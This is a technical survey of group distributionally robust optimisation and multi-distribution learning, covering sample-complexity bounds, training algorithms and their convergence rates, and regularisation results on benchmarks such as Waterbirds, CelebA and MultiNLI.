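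Haghtalab and colleagues replace the class with a finite *net*, a selection of models such that every model in the class behaves almost like some member of the selection on every group. The logarithm of the net's size is roughly $d$, so the finite algorithm works on it. But building the net requires knowing which inputs each group contains, and learning that takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples per group. The bound becomes

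$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{dk}{\varepsilon},$$

again up to logarithms. The additional term matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$, it is the smaller of the two only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 2.1%.

*The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) gives an algorithm that does not use a net. In each round, the algorithm draws a fresh sample from the current mixture and fits one model to it by ERM. It then measures that model's loss on a fresh batch from every group and adjusts the group weights with a multiplicative-weights update. It runs for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and trains on about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples in each, so the bound contains a term of order $d/\varepsilon^4$. This improves on fixed sample sizes only when there are more than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ groups, or 400 at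 $\varepsilon=5\%$.

Fewer examples are enough if the error may exceed OPT by a fixed percentage. For a worst-group risk of $(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$, the bound is about $(k+d/\alpha^2)/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With $\alpha=0.25$ and the same $d$, $k$ and $\varepsilon$, this is 6.4 million instead of 160 million.

Awasthi and colleagues posed the open problem of whether any algorithm could reach the lower bound of $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. Two papers showed later the same year that this was possible, using quite different methods.

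### Eliminating models or keeping the data

Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, gives an algorithm that recursively eliminates models that can't be optimal. Its bound is

$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{o(1)},$$

up to logarithms. The last factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of $k/\varepsilon$, though it can grow faster than a logarithm.

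*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) replaces that factor with a power of a logarithm. It starts from the same game as Awasthi and colleagues, in which the learner fits a model to the current mixture and the adversary uses multiplicative weights. The main change is that the learner keeps its training examples in a growing pool instead of discarding them after each round.

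Let $m$ be a number of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, and let $\bar w_g$ be the highest weight that group $g$ has had so far. The algorithm keeps a pool of examples, with about $m\,\bar w_g$ from group $g$. When a group's weight reaches twice the value last used to set its number of examples, the algorithm requests enough new examples to bring the pool up to the required size. In other rounds it fits the next model to the existing pool, giving each group's examples the group's current weight.

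Reusing the pool is safe here because $m$ is large enough to make the estimates accurate for every model and every set of group weights at once, including the current model and weights, which depend on the pool. The $k$ in $m$ comes from having to cover all possible weightings of the $k$ groups.

The adversary still uses fresh examples. In each round the algorithm draws about $k\bar w_g$ of them from group $g$, rounded up, so it measures the losses of groups with high weights more precisely.

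The total size of the pool is about $m\sum_g \bar w_g$, where $\bar w_g$ is group $g$'s highest weight over all rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, $\sum_g \bar w_g$ is at most a power of a logarithm. Without this bound, the sum could be as large as $k$ if each group dominated in some round, even though the weights in any one round sum to 1. The algorithm would then need about $k$ full samples, as before.

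Their argument rests on how slowly a weight can rise. With a step size of order $\varepsilon$, a weight could double in about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, but only if the later models did clearly better on the old mixture of groups than on the current one. The learner had already fitted a nearly optimal model to the old mixture, so if that mixture was close to the hardest possible, later models could do little better on it, and the doubling takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

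The whole game lasts only about $\ln(k/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and at most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time. Only a logarithmic number of groups can therefore ever climb from 1/8 to 1/4. For smaller weights, the proof combines groups whose weights rise together and shows that roughly $1/p$ groups ever reach a weight of about $p$. Each level of $p$ then contributes about 1 to the sum, and there are only about $\log_2 k$ levels. (The full proof also has to deal with mixtures that are far from the hardest, which can't occur too often.)

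The following table compares the bounds for $d=1{,}000$, $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Method | Order of the number of examples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample sizes | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 20 million |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2+dk/\varepsilon$ | 1.42 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^4+k/\varepsilon^2$ | 160 million |
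| Peng | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2\cdot(k/\varepsilon)^{o(1)}$ | 420,000 times a slowly growing factor |
| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 420,000 |
| Lower bound | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 420,000 |

One group alone would need 400,000 examples by the same count, so serving 50 groups costs only 5% more than serving one.

These figures show how the amount of data needed grows, but they aren't suitable for planning data collection. With the constants in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm and $\delta=0.05$, the same problem would take about 55 million rounds and a pool of at least 300 trillion examples. They chose the constants to make the proof work. A tuned version would surely need far less, but we can't work out from the theory how much less.

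The result extends beyond 0–1 loss and binary predictions. For real-valued models, Zhang and colleagues replace $d$ with a measure based on *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well the class can fit random signs. The bound on this measure must hold for every mixture of groups, not just for each group alone. They also allow several loss functions at once, with the worst case taken over groups and losses together. For $R$ losses, the amount of data needed rises by at most a power of $\ln R$.

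### Efficiency given a way to fit one dataset

An algorithm that needs few samples can still be slow. The finite-class method updates a probability for every model, which is infeasible for a class of $2^{1000}$ models. Theorists therefore ask whether an algorithm is *oracle-efficient*, meaning that it uses the class only through an ERM subroutine, which takes a weighted dataset and returns the model in the class with the lowest weighted loss.

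The algorithms of Awasthi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues are both oracle-efficient. Zhang and colleagues' method calls the subroutine once per round, on the order of $\ln(k/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times in total, and works even when the subroutine returns a model that is only nearly the best. Oracle efficiency is therefore possible with $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, which settled another of Awasthi and colleagues' open problems. Peng's algorithm takes exponential time even with the subroutine.

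The subroutine itself may be slow, because finding the model with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard for many model classes, even on one dataset. Oracle efficiency means only that training a model for many groups requires no other kind of search.

### Random and deterministic predictions

All of these bounds on OPT + $\varepsilon$ allow a randomised predictor. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the predictor picks one of the models from the $T$ rounds at random for each new input, so two patients with identical records could receive different predictions. Each model suits the mixture from its own round and may be poor for some group. The proof bounds only the models' average error, which is the expected error over the random choice.

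Randomising saves data because it spreads individual models' failures across the groups. Suppose each of 50 models has an error of 10% on 49 groups and 30% on the other, and the group with 30% error is different for each model. Picking a model at random gives an expected error of 10.4% on every group. The class may also contain a model with 10% error on every group, but finding it among a huge number of models that are almost as good could take much more data.

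Zhang and colleagues prove that this difference can be very large. For some problems, any algorithm that must output a single deterministic model from the class needs at least on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. In these cases, the requirement cancels the entire reduction in examples from adaptive sampling. The theorem applies when $\varepsilon$ is below 1% and $d$ is at least $2\ln(8k)$. Because it concerns the hardest problems, a particular class with well-behaved groups may need fewer examples.

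A deterministic predictor outside the class needs less data. The majority vote of the models needs no further data, but it only guarantees an error of at most 2·OPT + $\varepsilon$. If OPT is 20% and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, that allows an error of 45%. When OPT is zero, doubling it adds no error, which is why voting works so well in the realisable case.

One can also make the random choice once for each possible input and keep it, so that the same input always gets the same prediction. If every input is rare, the errors average out over the inputs. With 50 groups and no input more probable than 1 in 100,000 in any group, there is at least a 95% chance that no group's error exceeds its expected value by more than 0.6 percentage points. A hash function, which turns each input into a fixed but random-looking number, can replace the stored choices.

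This fails when a few inputs account for most of a group. For example, one group might consist of four equally likely inputs, all labelled 1, and another of the same four inputs, all labelled 0. Tossing a coin gives an expected error of 50% on both groups. A deterministic rule matches this only if it predicts 1 for exactly two of the four inputs. With many overlapping sets of four, a rule that does so for every set may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. Turning a randomised predictor into an equally good deterministic one can therefore be computationally hard even when the learner knows the distributions exactly.

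Convex problems avoid the difficulty altogether. If the loss is convex in the parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex, the learner can average the parameters from all rounds instead of choosing among the models at random. By convexity, the loss of the averaged model is at most the average loss of the models. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, a single deterministic model then reaches OPT + $\varepsilon$ with

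$$O\!\left(\frac{D+k\ln(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

examples, where $D$ measures the size of the parameter space. This was the first bound on how much data group DRO needs to do well on new examples. It covers models such as logistic regression, but the losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so averaging the parameters of several networks carries no such guarantee.

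## How group DRO is trained and what it costs to compute

Neural networks train in many small steps, each on a few examples, so a practical group DRO algorithm has to work in small steps too. Sagawa and colleagues designed one that updates both the learner and the adversary using one example at a time.

### One step of the algorithm

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $q$ for the group weights, which usually start out equal. Each step has five parts:

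1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random, whatever its size or weight.
2. Draw one example $(x,y)$ from that group.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the current model's loss on the example.
4. Divide all the weights by their total.
5. Update the model with $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\, q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$, using the new weight.

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so moving $\theta$ the opposite way lowers the loss. The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how far the weights and the parameters move. Without the factor $q_g$ in the last line, the algorithm would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on an equal mixture of the groups.

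Take a model that consists of one number, $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. The correct answer is always 0 in group 1 and always 1 in group 2, and the loss is the squared difference. On a 95–5 mix of the groups, ERM chooses $\theta=0.05$, with a loss of about 0.90 on group 2. Here are two steps from that point, with equal weights, $\eta_q=0.5$ and $\eta_\theta=0.1$:

| Step | Group picked | Loss | Gradient | New weights (group 1, group 2) | New $\theta$ |
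|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9025 | −1.9 | 0.389, 0.611 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0276 | 0.332 | 0.392, 0.608 | 0.153 |

In step 1, group 2's weight becomes $0.5\times e^{0.451}\approx 0.785$, and dividing by the new total of 1.285 gives 0.611. The parameter then rises by $0.1\times0.611\times1.9\approx0.116$. Step 2 lowers it by only 0.013, because group 1's gradient and weight are both smaller.

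Group 1 gains a little weight in step 2 even though its loss is low, because any group with a positive loss gains weight when the algorithm picks it. Group 2 gains far more when it is picked, so its weight grows relative to group 1's for as long as its loss is higher. The robust solution is $\theta=0.5$, where both losses are 0.25 and equal weights balance the two gradients.

Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm chose the groups with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version shifts the groups' weights gradually. In practice they use minibatches, which are small sets of examples processed together, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

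Picking groups equally often also means that the model trains on each example from a small group many times. Waterbirds has four groups, so under the algorithm as written the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land supply a quarter of all draws. Each photograph is drawn about 21 times as often as in ordinary training, which makes it easier to memorise.

### Cheap steps, but how many?

Group DRO spends almost all of each training step computing the loss and its gradient, which ordinary training also does. It adds only an update of $k$ numbers. Sagawa and colleagues report that its run time differs from that of SGD by less than 5% for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). This comparison does not show how many epochs group DRO needs.

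For convex losses, they prove a bound on that too. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group risk exceeds OPT after $T$ steps, when the final model uses the average of the parameters from all the steps. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2k\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\ln k)}{T}}.$$

$B_\Theta$ is the largest allowed size of the parameters and $B_\nabla$ is the steepest slope of the loss. Their product appears because the learner takes longer to search a large space with steep losses. $B_\ell$ is the largest possible loss, and it appears with $\ln k$ because the adversary has to find the worst of $k$ groups. Since $T$ is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many steps.

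The $k$ in front comes from picking groups uniformly. Each group has a $1/k$ chance of being observed, so the proof multiplies an observed loss by $k$ to make the estimate right on average. With 50 groups, the estimate for a group whose loss is 0.3 is 15 when that group is picked, about one step in 50, and 0 otherwise. The model's gradients get the same factor.

Setting $k\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ equal to $\varepsilon$ gives about 3.9 million steps for $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Including the constants, with every $B$ equal to 1, raises this to about 196 million. For four groups, as in Waterbirds, the same calculation without the constants gives about 8,900 steps. These are upper bounds from a proof, and the algorithm may well converge sooner.

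### Visiting the groups that matter

Picking groups uniformly seems wasteful when their weights are uneven. If one of 50 groups holds 90% of the weight, the algorithm still samples it in only one step out of 50 on average. In the other steps, it samples groups whose gradients it scales down to almost nothing.

Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, sample the group according to its weight instead. The model can then take a full gradient step, because the sampling already accounts for the weight. The adversary estimates the losses as in Exp3. They announced an error of order $\sqrt{k/T}$, which gives 20,000 steps in the example.

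They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. In their construction, the model is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. All but the last group have an expected loss of $\frac12+\delta(1-\theta)$, and the last has $\frac12+\delta\theta$, with coin-toss noise around these values. The best choice is $\theta=\frac12$. But if the loss of one group other than the last is raised by $\delta$, that group is the worst at every $\theta$, and the best choice becomes $\theta=1$.

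Every $\theta$ misses the optimum by at least $\delta/4$ in one of the two situations. An algorithm therefore has to check each of $k-1$ noisy losses for a rise of $\delta$, which takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ examples per loss.

The lower bound stands, but the upper bound of $\sqrt{k/T}$ proves less than it seemed to. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, pointed out that it evaluates the final model under group weights fixed in advance. The worst group, however, depends on the run. Suppose each run produces a model with a loss of 1 on one of 50 groups, chosen uniformly at random, and 0 on the rest. Any group named beforehand has an expected loss of 0.02, but the worst-group loss is always 1.

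In a January 2025 revision, retitled *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma and colleagues give $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ as the full guarantee. They keep $\sqrt{k/T}$ only for the weaker comparison with fixed weights. Under the revised full guarantee, the example takes about 78,000 steps, still 50 times fewer than the bound for the original algorithm.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues had meanwhile proved the same rate with high probability, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average over runs. Their adversary uses a variant of Exp3 that estimates $1-\ell$ and adds a small constant to the probability in the denominator. This limits how large the estimate can get but biases it slightly. With 50 groups and 78,000 steps, the constant is 0.0005, so the estimate for a group with a probability of 0.0001 is at most about 1,700 instead of 10,000.

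They also describe a version that draws one example from every group in each step. It needs far fewer steps but the same number of examples, so it suits hardware that can process many examples at once:

| Method | Examples per step | Error after $T$ steps | Steps for $k=50$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | $k\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ | 3.9 million | 3.9 million |
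| Soma and colleagues, revised | 1 | $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Zhang, Bai and colleagues, one group per step | 1 | $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Zhang, Bai and colleagues, every group | 50 | $\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ | 1,600 | 78,000 |
| Lower bound | 1 | $\sqrt{k/T}$ | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The table omits constants. It is an open question whether the remaining $\ln k$ can be removed. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite a conjecture that it can't, at least in the related problem of choosing among options against an opponent who reacts to earlier choices.

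Soma and colleagues also compared the algorithms in practice, tuning each one's step sizes separately. They trained linear models to predict whether people in US census data earn more than $50,000, with six groups defined by race and gender. Their algorithms converged faster than the original. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, the advantage grew with the number of groups, as the theory predicts. These experiments measure worst-group loss only on the training data, so they don't test accuracy on new examples.

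### Limited supplies of data

The rates above assume that the algorithm can request a fresh example from any group at any time. Most people who train a model have a fixed dataset instead. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, take the largest average loss of any group on that dataset as the objective. This makes *variance reduction* possible. Such a method occasionally makes a full pass through the data to compute an exact gradient, and between passes it uses single examples only to estimate how the gradient has changed. The full passes add computation, but the noise in the gradient estimates shrinks as the parameters settle.

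Groups may also have very different numbers of examples. If one group has 10,000 and another has 400, drawing equally from both leaves most of the large group unused. Zhang, Bai and colleagues first tried drawing from each group in proportion to its size and rescaling the risks to match. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the remaining error is then about 0.01 on the large group but 0.25 on the small one, compared with 0.05 from training on the small group alone. Their better method takes at most 400 steps, each with a larger minibatch from the larger group. The errors are then about 0.013 and 0.053, close to those from training on each group separately.

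In other applications the limit changes over time. The number of phones with a good connection varies from hour to hour, as does the number of doctors free to label records. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, let the number of groups queried in step $t$ be any $r_t$ from 1 to $k$. Their algorithm picks one group by weight and the other $r_t-1$ at random, and it corrects each observation for the probability of having made it. Up to constants, the error after $T$ steps is at most

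$$\frac1T\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{k}{r_t}\ln k}.$$

If $r_t$ is always the same number $r$, the number of steps is inversely proportional to $r$ and the total number of examples doesn't change. For the same average $r_t$, more steps are needed when $r_t$ varies. By this bound, a system with 50 groups that alternates between querying 1 and 25 of them needs nearly seven times as many steps as one that queries 13 every time, although both use the same number of examples per step on average. The steps that query only one group account for most of the bound, because $k/r_t$ is 50 in those steps and only 2 in the others.

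The algorithm can also stop at any time. The original guarantees use step sizes based on a total number of steps chosen in advance. An earlier any-time version by Zhang, Bai and colleagues avoided this, but its error had an extra factor of $\ln t$. Bai, Yu and colleagues remove that factor.

Fewer examples may also be enough when only a few groups have risks close to the worst at any one setting of the parameters. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2025) calls a problem $(\lambda,\beta)$-sparse if, at every setting, there is a set of at most $\beta$ groups whose risks are all at least $\lambda$ higher than those of every other group. The groups in this set may differ between settings. If three of 50 groups have risks near 30% and the rest stay below 10%, then $\beta=3$ and $\lambda=0.2$ describe that setting. The gap helps because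 an algorithm can rule out a group that is clearly not the worst without measuring its risk precisely.

Nguyen and colleagues give an algorithm that adapts to the best $\lambda$ and $\beta$ for which the condition holds, up to logarithmic factors, without being given them in advance. They report savings on synthetic and real data. The condition is still hard to meet, because training tends to lower the risks of the worst groups until they match those of the next worst. If 40 groups end up at nearly the same risk, the algorithm can save little.

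### Training without a central computer

In some systems, each group's data stay with a separate worker, such as a hospital, that exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026) say in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* that earlier decentralised methods changed the objective by penalising uneven group weights. Those methods' guarantees also applied to an average of all the workers' models, which no single worker has.

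The adversary needs a measure of how worker 1's model performs on worker 2's data, which neither worker can compute alone. Bai, Sun and colleagues instead have each worker test its own model on its own data, and they bound the resulting error by the distance between the workers' models. The local tests are therefore accurate enough if the models stay close together. For example, if two models differ by 0.01 and the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, their risks on the same data differ by at most 0.02.

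One version uses a small central server that stores only the $k$ group weights. Each worker sends it one number per step, the current loss, and gets back one number, its new weight. The workers pass the much larger gradients between neighbours and average them repeatedly, a procedure known as *gossip*. A fully decentralised version has no server, and every worker keeps its own copy of the group weights.

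For convex losses, each worker's own averaged model has an error of order $\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ after $T$ updates. This matches the rate for a central computer that draws from every group at each step. But $T$ does not count the rounds of gossip within each update, and information takes more rounds to cross a sparsely connected network.

### Neural networks

None of these convergence rates applies to neural networks, because the proofs need convexity both to guarantee that the learner has low regret and to justify averaging the parameters. Soma and colleagues state that their analysis covers only the convex case, though their algorithms also outperformed the original algorithm on deep networks.

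The adversary's half of the argument survives. Zhang, Bai and colleagues assume only that losses lie between 0 and 1 when they bound its regret, so the bound holds whatever sequence of models the learner produces. If each step draws a fresh example, then

$$\max_g\frac1T\sum_{t}R_g(\theta_t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t}\sum_g q_{t,g}R_g(\theta_t)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{T}}\right),$$

where $q_{t,g}$ is group $g$'s weight at step $t$. Suppose the weighted risk averages 0.10 over a run and the last term is 0.02. Choosing one of the run's models at random for each prediction then gives an expected risk of at most 0.12 on every group. This is a real guarantee for a network, but it doesn't involve OPT. A much better model might exist, and SGD might never find it.

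Sagawa and colleagues note that, under regularity conditions, some group weights make the robust model a *stationary point* of the weighted risk, where the gradient is zero. With convex losses a stationary point is a minimum, but otherwise it may be a maximum or a saddle point, so the model's parameters can stop changing during training without having minimised the worst-group risk.

Practice also differs from the theorem in which model is used. The theorem concerns the average of the parameters over all training steps, but for their main comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back for such choices. The case for group DRO in neural networks therefore depends on how trained models perform, and the convergence rates mainly guide the design of algorithms.

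### When one noisy group takes all the weight

A faster algorithm doesn't help if the objective itself favours a group that is merely noisy, like client 2 in Mohri and colleagues' example. To see what happens to the weights, return to the model that predicts a single number, with correct answers of 0 in group 1. Let the answers in group 2 now be −1 or 3 with equal probability, so that they still average 1. The expected losses are

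$$R_1(\theta)=\theta^2,\qquad R_2(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2+4.$$

The 4 is noise that no prediction can remove. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, group 2's loss exceeds group 1's by at least 3. With $\eta_q=0.5$, each update on the two expected losses multiplies the ratio of group 2's weight to group 1's by at least $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$. After four updates from equal weights, group 2 holds more than 99.7% of the total weight. An algorithm that samples groups in proportion to their weights would then draw nearly all its examples from group 2.

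The model ends up at $\theta=1$, where the losses are 1 and 4. At $\theta=0.5$ they would be 0.25 and 4.25. Group DRO thus quadruples group 1's loss to lower group 2's by 6%. Group 2's weight keeps growing even after $\theta$ reaches 1, where that group's loss is at its minimum.

Capping the group weights limits the damage a noisy group can do. If no group's weight can exceed $1/r$ of the total, the objective becomes the average risk of the $r$ worst groups. With $r=5$, one noisy group among 50 gets at most 20% of the weight, and at least four others share the rest. Zhang, Bai and colleagues and Soma and colleagues both give algorithms for this objective. The cap works only when there are clearly fewer than $r$ noisy groups, and a larger $r$ gives less protection to a group on which the model really does perform badly.

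A more direct remedy compares each group's loss with the best loss attainable on that group:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\left[R_g(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_g(\theta')\right].$$

The quantity in brackets is the *excess risk*. Agarwal and Zhang proposed this objective in 2022 and called it minimax regret optimisation. Oren and colleagues' correction for difficult topics in text uses the same idea. In the example, subtracting 0 from group 1's loss and 4 from group 2's leaves $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, and the solution is $\theta=0.5$.

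Nobody knows the best attainable losses in advance, so in principle each group needs its own reference model, and 50 groups require 50 more models. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, study how to optimise this objective efficiently. Errors in the reference losses also affect the solution. If group 2's best loss is estimated as 4.2 instead of 4, the solution moves to $\theta=0.4$ and group 2's true excess risk rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The best loss is hardest to estimate for small groups, which are often the ones that group DRO is supposed to protect.

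Excess risk also leaves out any loss that the chosen class of models can't avoid. If a straight-line classifier can't separate the healthy patients from the sick ones at one hospital, that hospital's best attainable error is high, and the objective subtracts that error just as it subtracts noise, even though a richer model might have served those patients well. If the best attainable error is 30% and the hospital needs at most 10%, a model with a small excess risk still has too high an error for the hospital to use.

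## Why group DRO needs regularisation in large neural networks

A large neural network can often fit every example in its training set. Its training loss is then close to zero on every group, so both the average and worst-group losses are nearly optimal. This leaves group DRO with almost nothing to correct, even if the network does badly on new examples from one of the groups.

Let $\hat R_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$'s training examples. The group's true risk is

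$$R_g(\theta)=\hat R_g(\theta)+\delta_g(\theta),$$

where $\delta_g$, the *generalisation gap*, is the additional loss on new examples. Group DRO directly lowers only the first term. Once that term is zero for all $k$ groups, the worst-group risk equals the largest gap. Changing the group weights then has no effect, because any weighted sum of zeros is zero.

The gap tends to be largest for small groups. In Waterbirds, a network can classify 95% of the training photographs correctly from the background alone and memorise the rest. After memorising the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, it may still mistake a new waterbird on land for a landbird. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reproduces this in simulated data with one spurious feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 features of random noise. ERM separates most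 examples by the spurious feature and uses the noise to memorise the exceptions.

### Three datasets with small groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds and two larger datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", and 30% of the other pairs.

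Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group:

| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 3,498 landbirds on land | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 71,629 women without blond hair | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 67,376 entailments without negation | 1,521 entailments with negation |

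They used ResNet50, a standard image network, and BERT, a language model, both already trained on other data. For Waterbirds, they placed half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small for accuracy on them to be measured reliably. They point out that typical applications lack such a balanced validation set, which would make tuning for the worst group harder.

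### With and without strong regularisation

*Regularisation* means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms. One, an *ℓ2 penalty*, adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other, *early stopping*, ends training before the network fits all the training data. They trained the image networks for one epoch, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.

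The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
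| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on every group's training examples. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO did not improve worst-group test accuracy in this setting. That is right for CelebA and nearly right for MultiNLI, but their figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds. The sampling error is about two points, so the size of the test set can't explain the gain. It may partly reflect variation between training runs, but it also suggests that two networks with almost no training loss can still perform differently on new examples.

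Regularisation without group DRO lowers accuracy on the worst group. With the strong ℓ2 penalty on Waterbirds, ERM could no longer fit all the training data, and its worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7%. Group DRO reached 97.5% with the same penalty. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to the test set. Group DRO needs regularisation because minimising the worst-group loss leads to a different model from minimising the average loss only when the network can't fit every group.

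With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was modestly lower than ERM's, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Compared with ERM under standard training, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was about 4 points lower, but its worst-group accuracy was 26 points higher. The best form of regularisation depended on the model. A stronger ℓ2 penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

By 2026, strong regularisation had become standard advice. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) both describe it as the way to make group DRO work in such networks.

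More recently, in *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama language models to label what patients and clinicians are doing in their messages, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The nine main labels served as groups. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score for these labels by an average of 1.9 points out of 100. F1 penalises both missed and false labels.

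The paper's own variant raises a group's weight only if the group remains difficult over many steps, and it improved all four Llama models. In a separate test, stronger regularisation lowered the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed the range across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. These results support regularisation, but they also suggest that noisy group weights can themselves do harm when data are scarce, as in this training set of only 1,268 sentences.

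### Allowing for unequal gaps

Even with a strong ℓ2 penalty, the gaps remain unequal. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on the test set than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\left[\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right].$$

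Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant the user has to tune. With $C=2$, the adjustment is 0.267 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.034 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group therefore counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is 0.233 below the large group's.

This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The smallest CelebA group is about 25 times larger than the smallest Waterbirds group, so the same $C$ makes less difference, and the gaps there were already more even. Setting $C$ too high improves the small groups but makes the large ones worse, as happened with $C=4$ on Waterbirds.

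The adjustment can't replace regularisation. It changes which group counts as the worst, but if the network fits every group, no group's loss has a gradient that would change the model.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also bounds the worst-group test risk of a method that applies group DRO in both training and tuning. The group with the fewest examples limits the bound at both levels.

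### Fixed weights instead of a moving target

A simpler alternative is *importance weighting*, which gives each group a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its share of the data. In Waterbirds, a photograph of a waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues implemented this by sampling all groups equally often, and they tuned the ℓ2 penalty and stopping time for every method. The worst-group test accuracies were:

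| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

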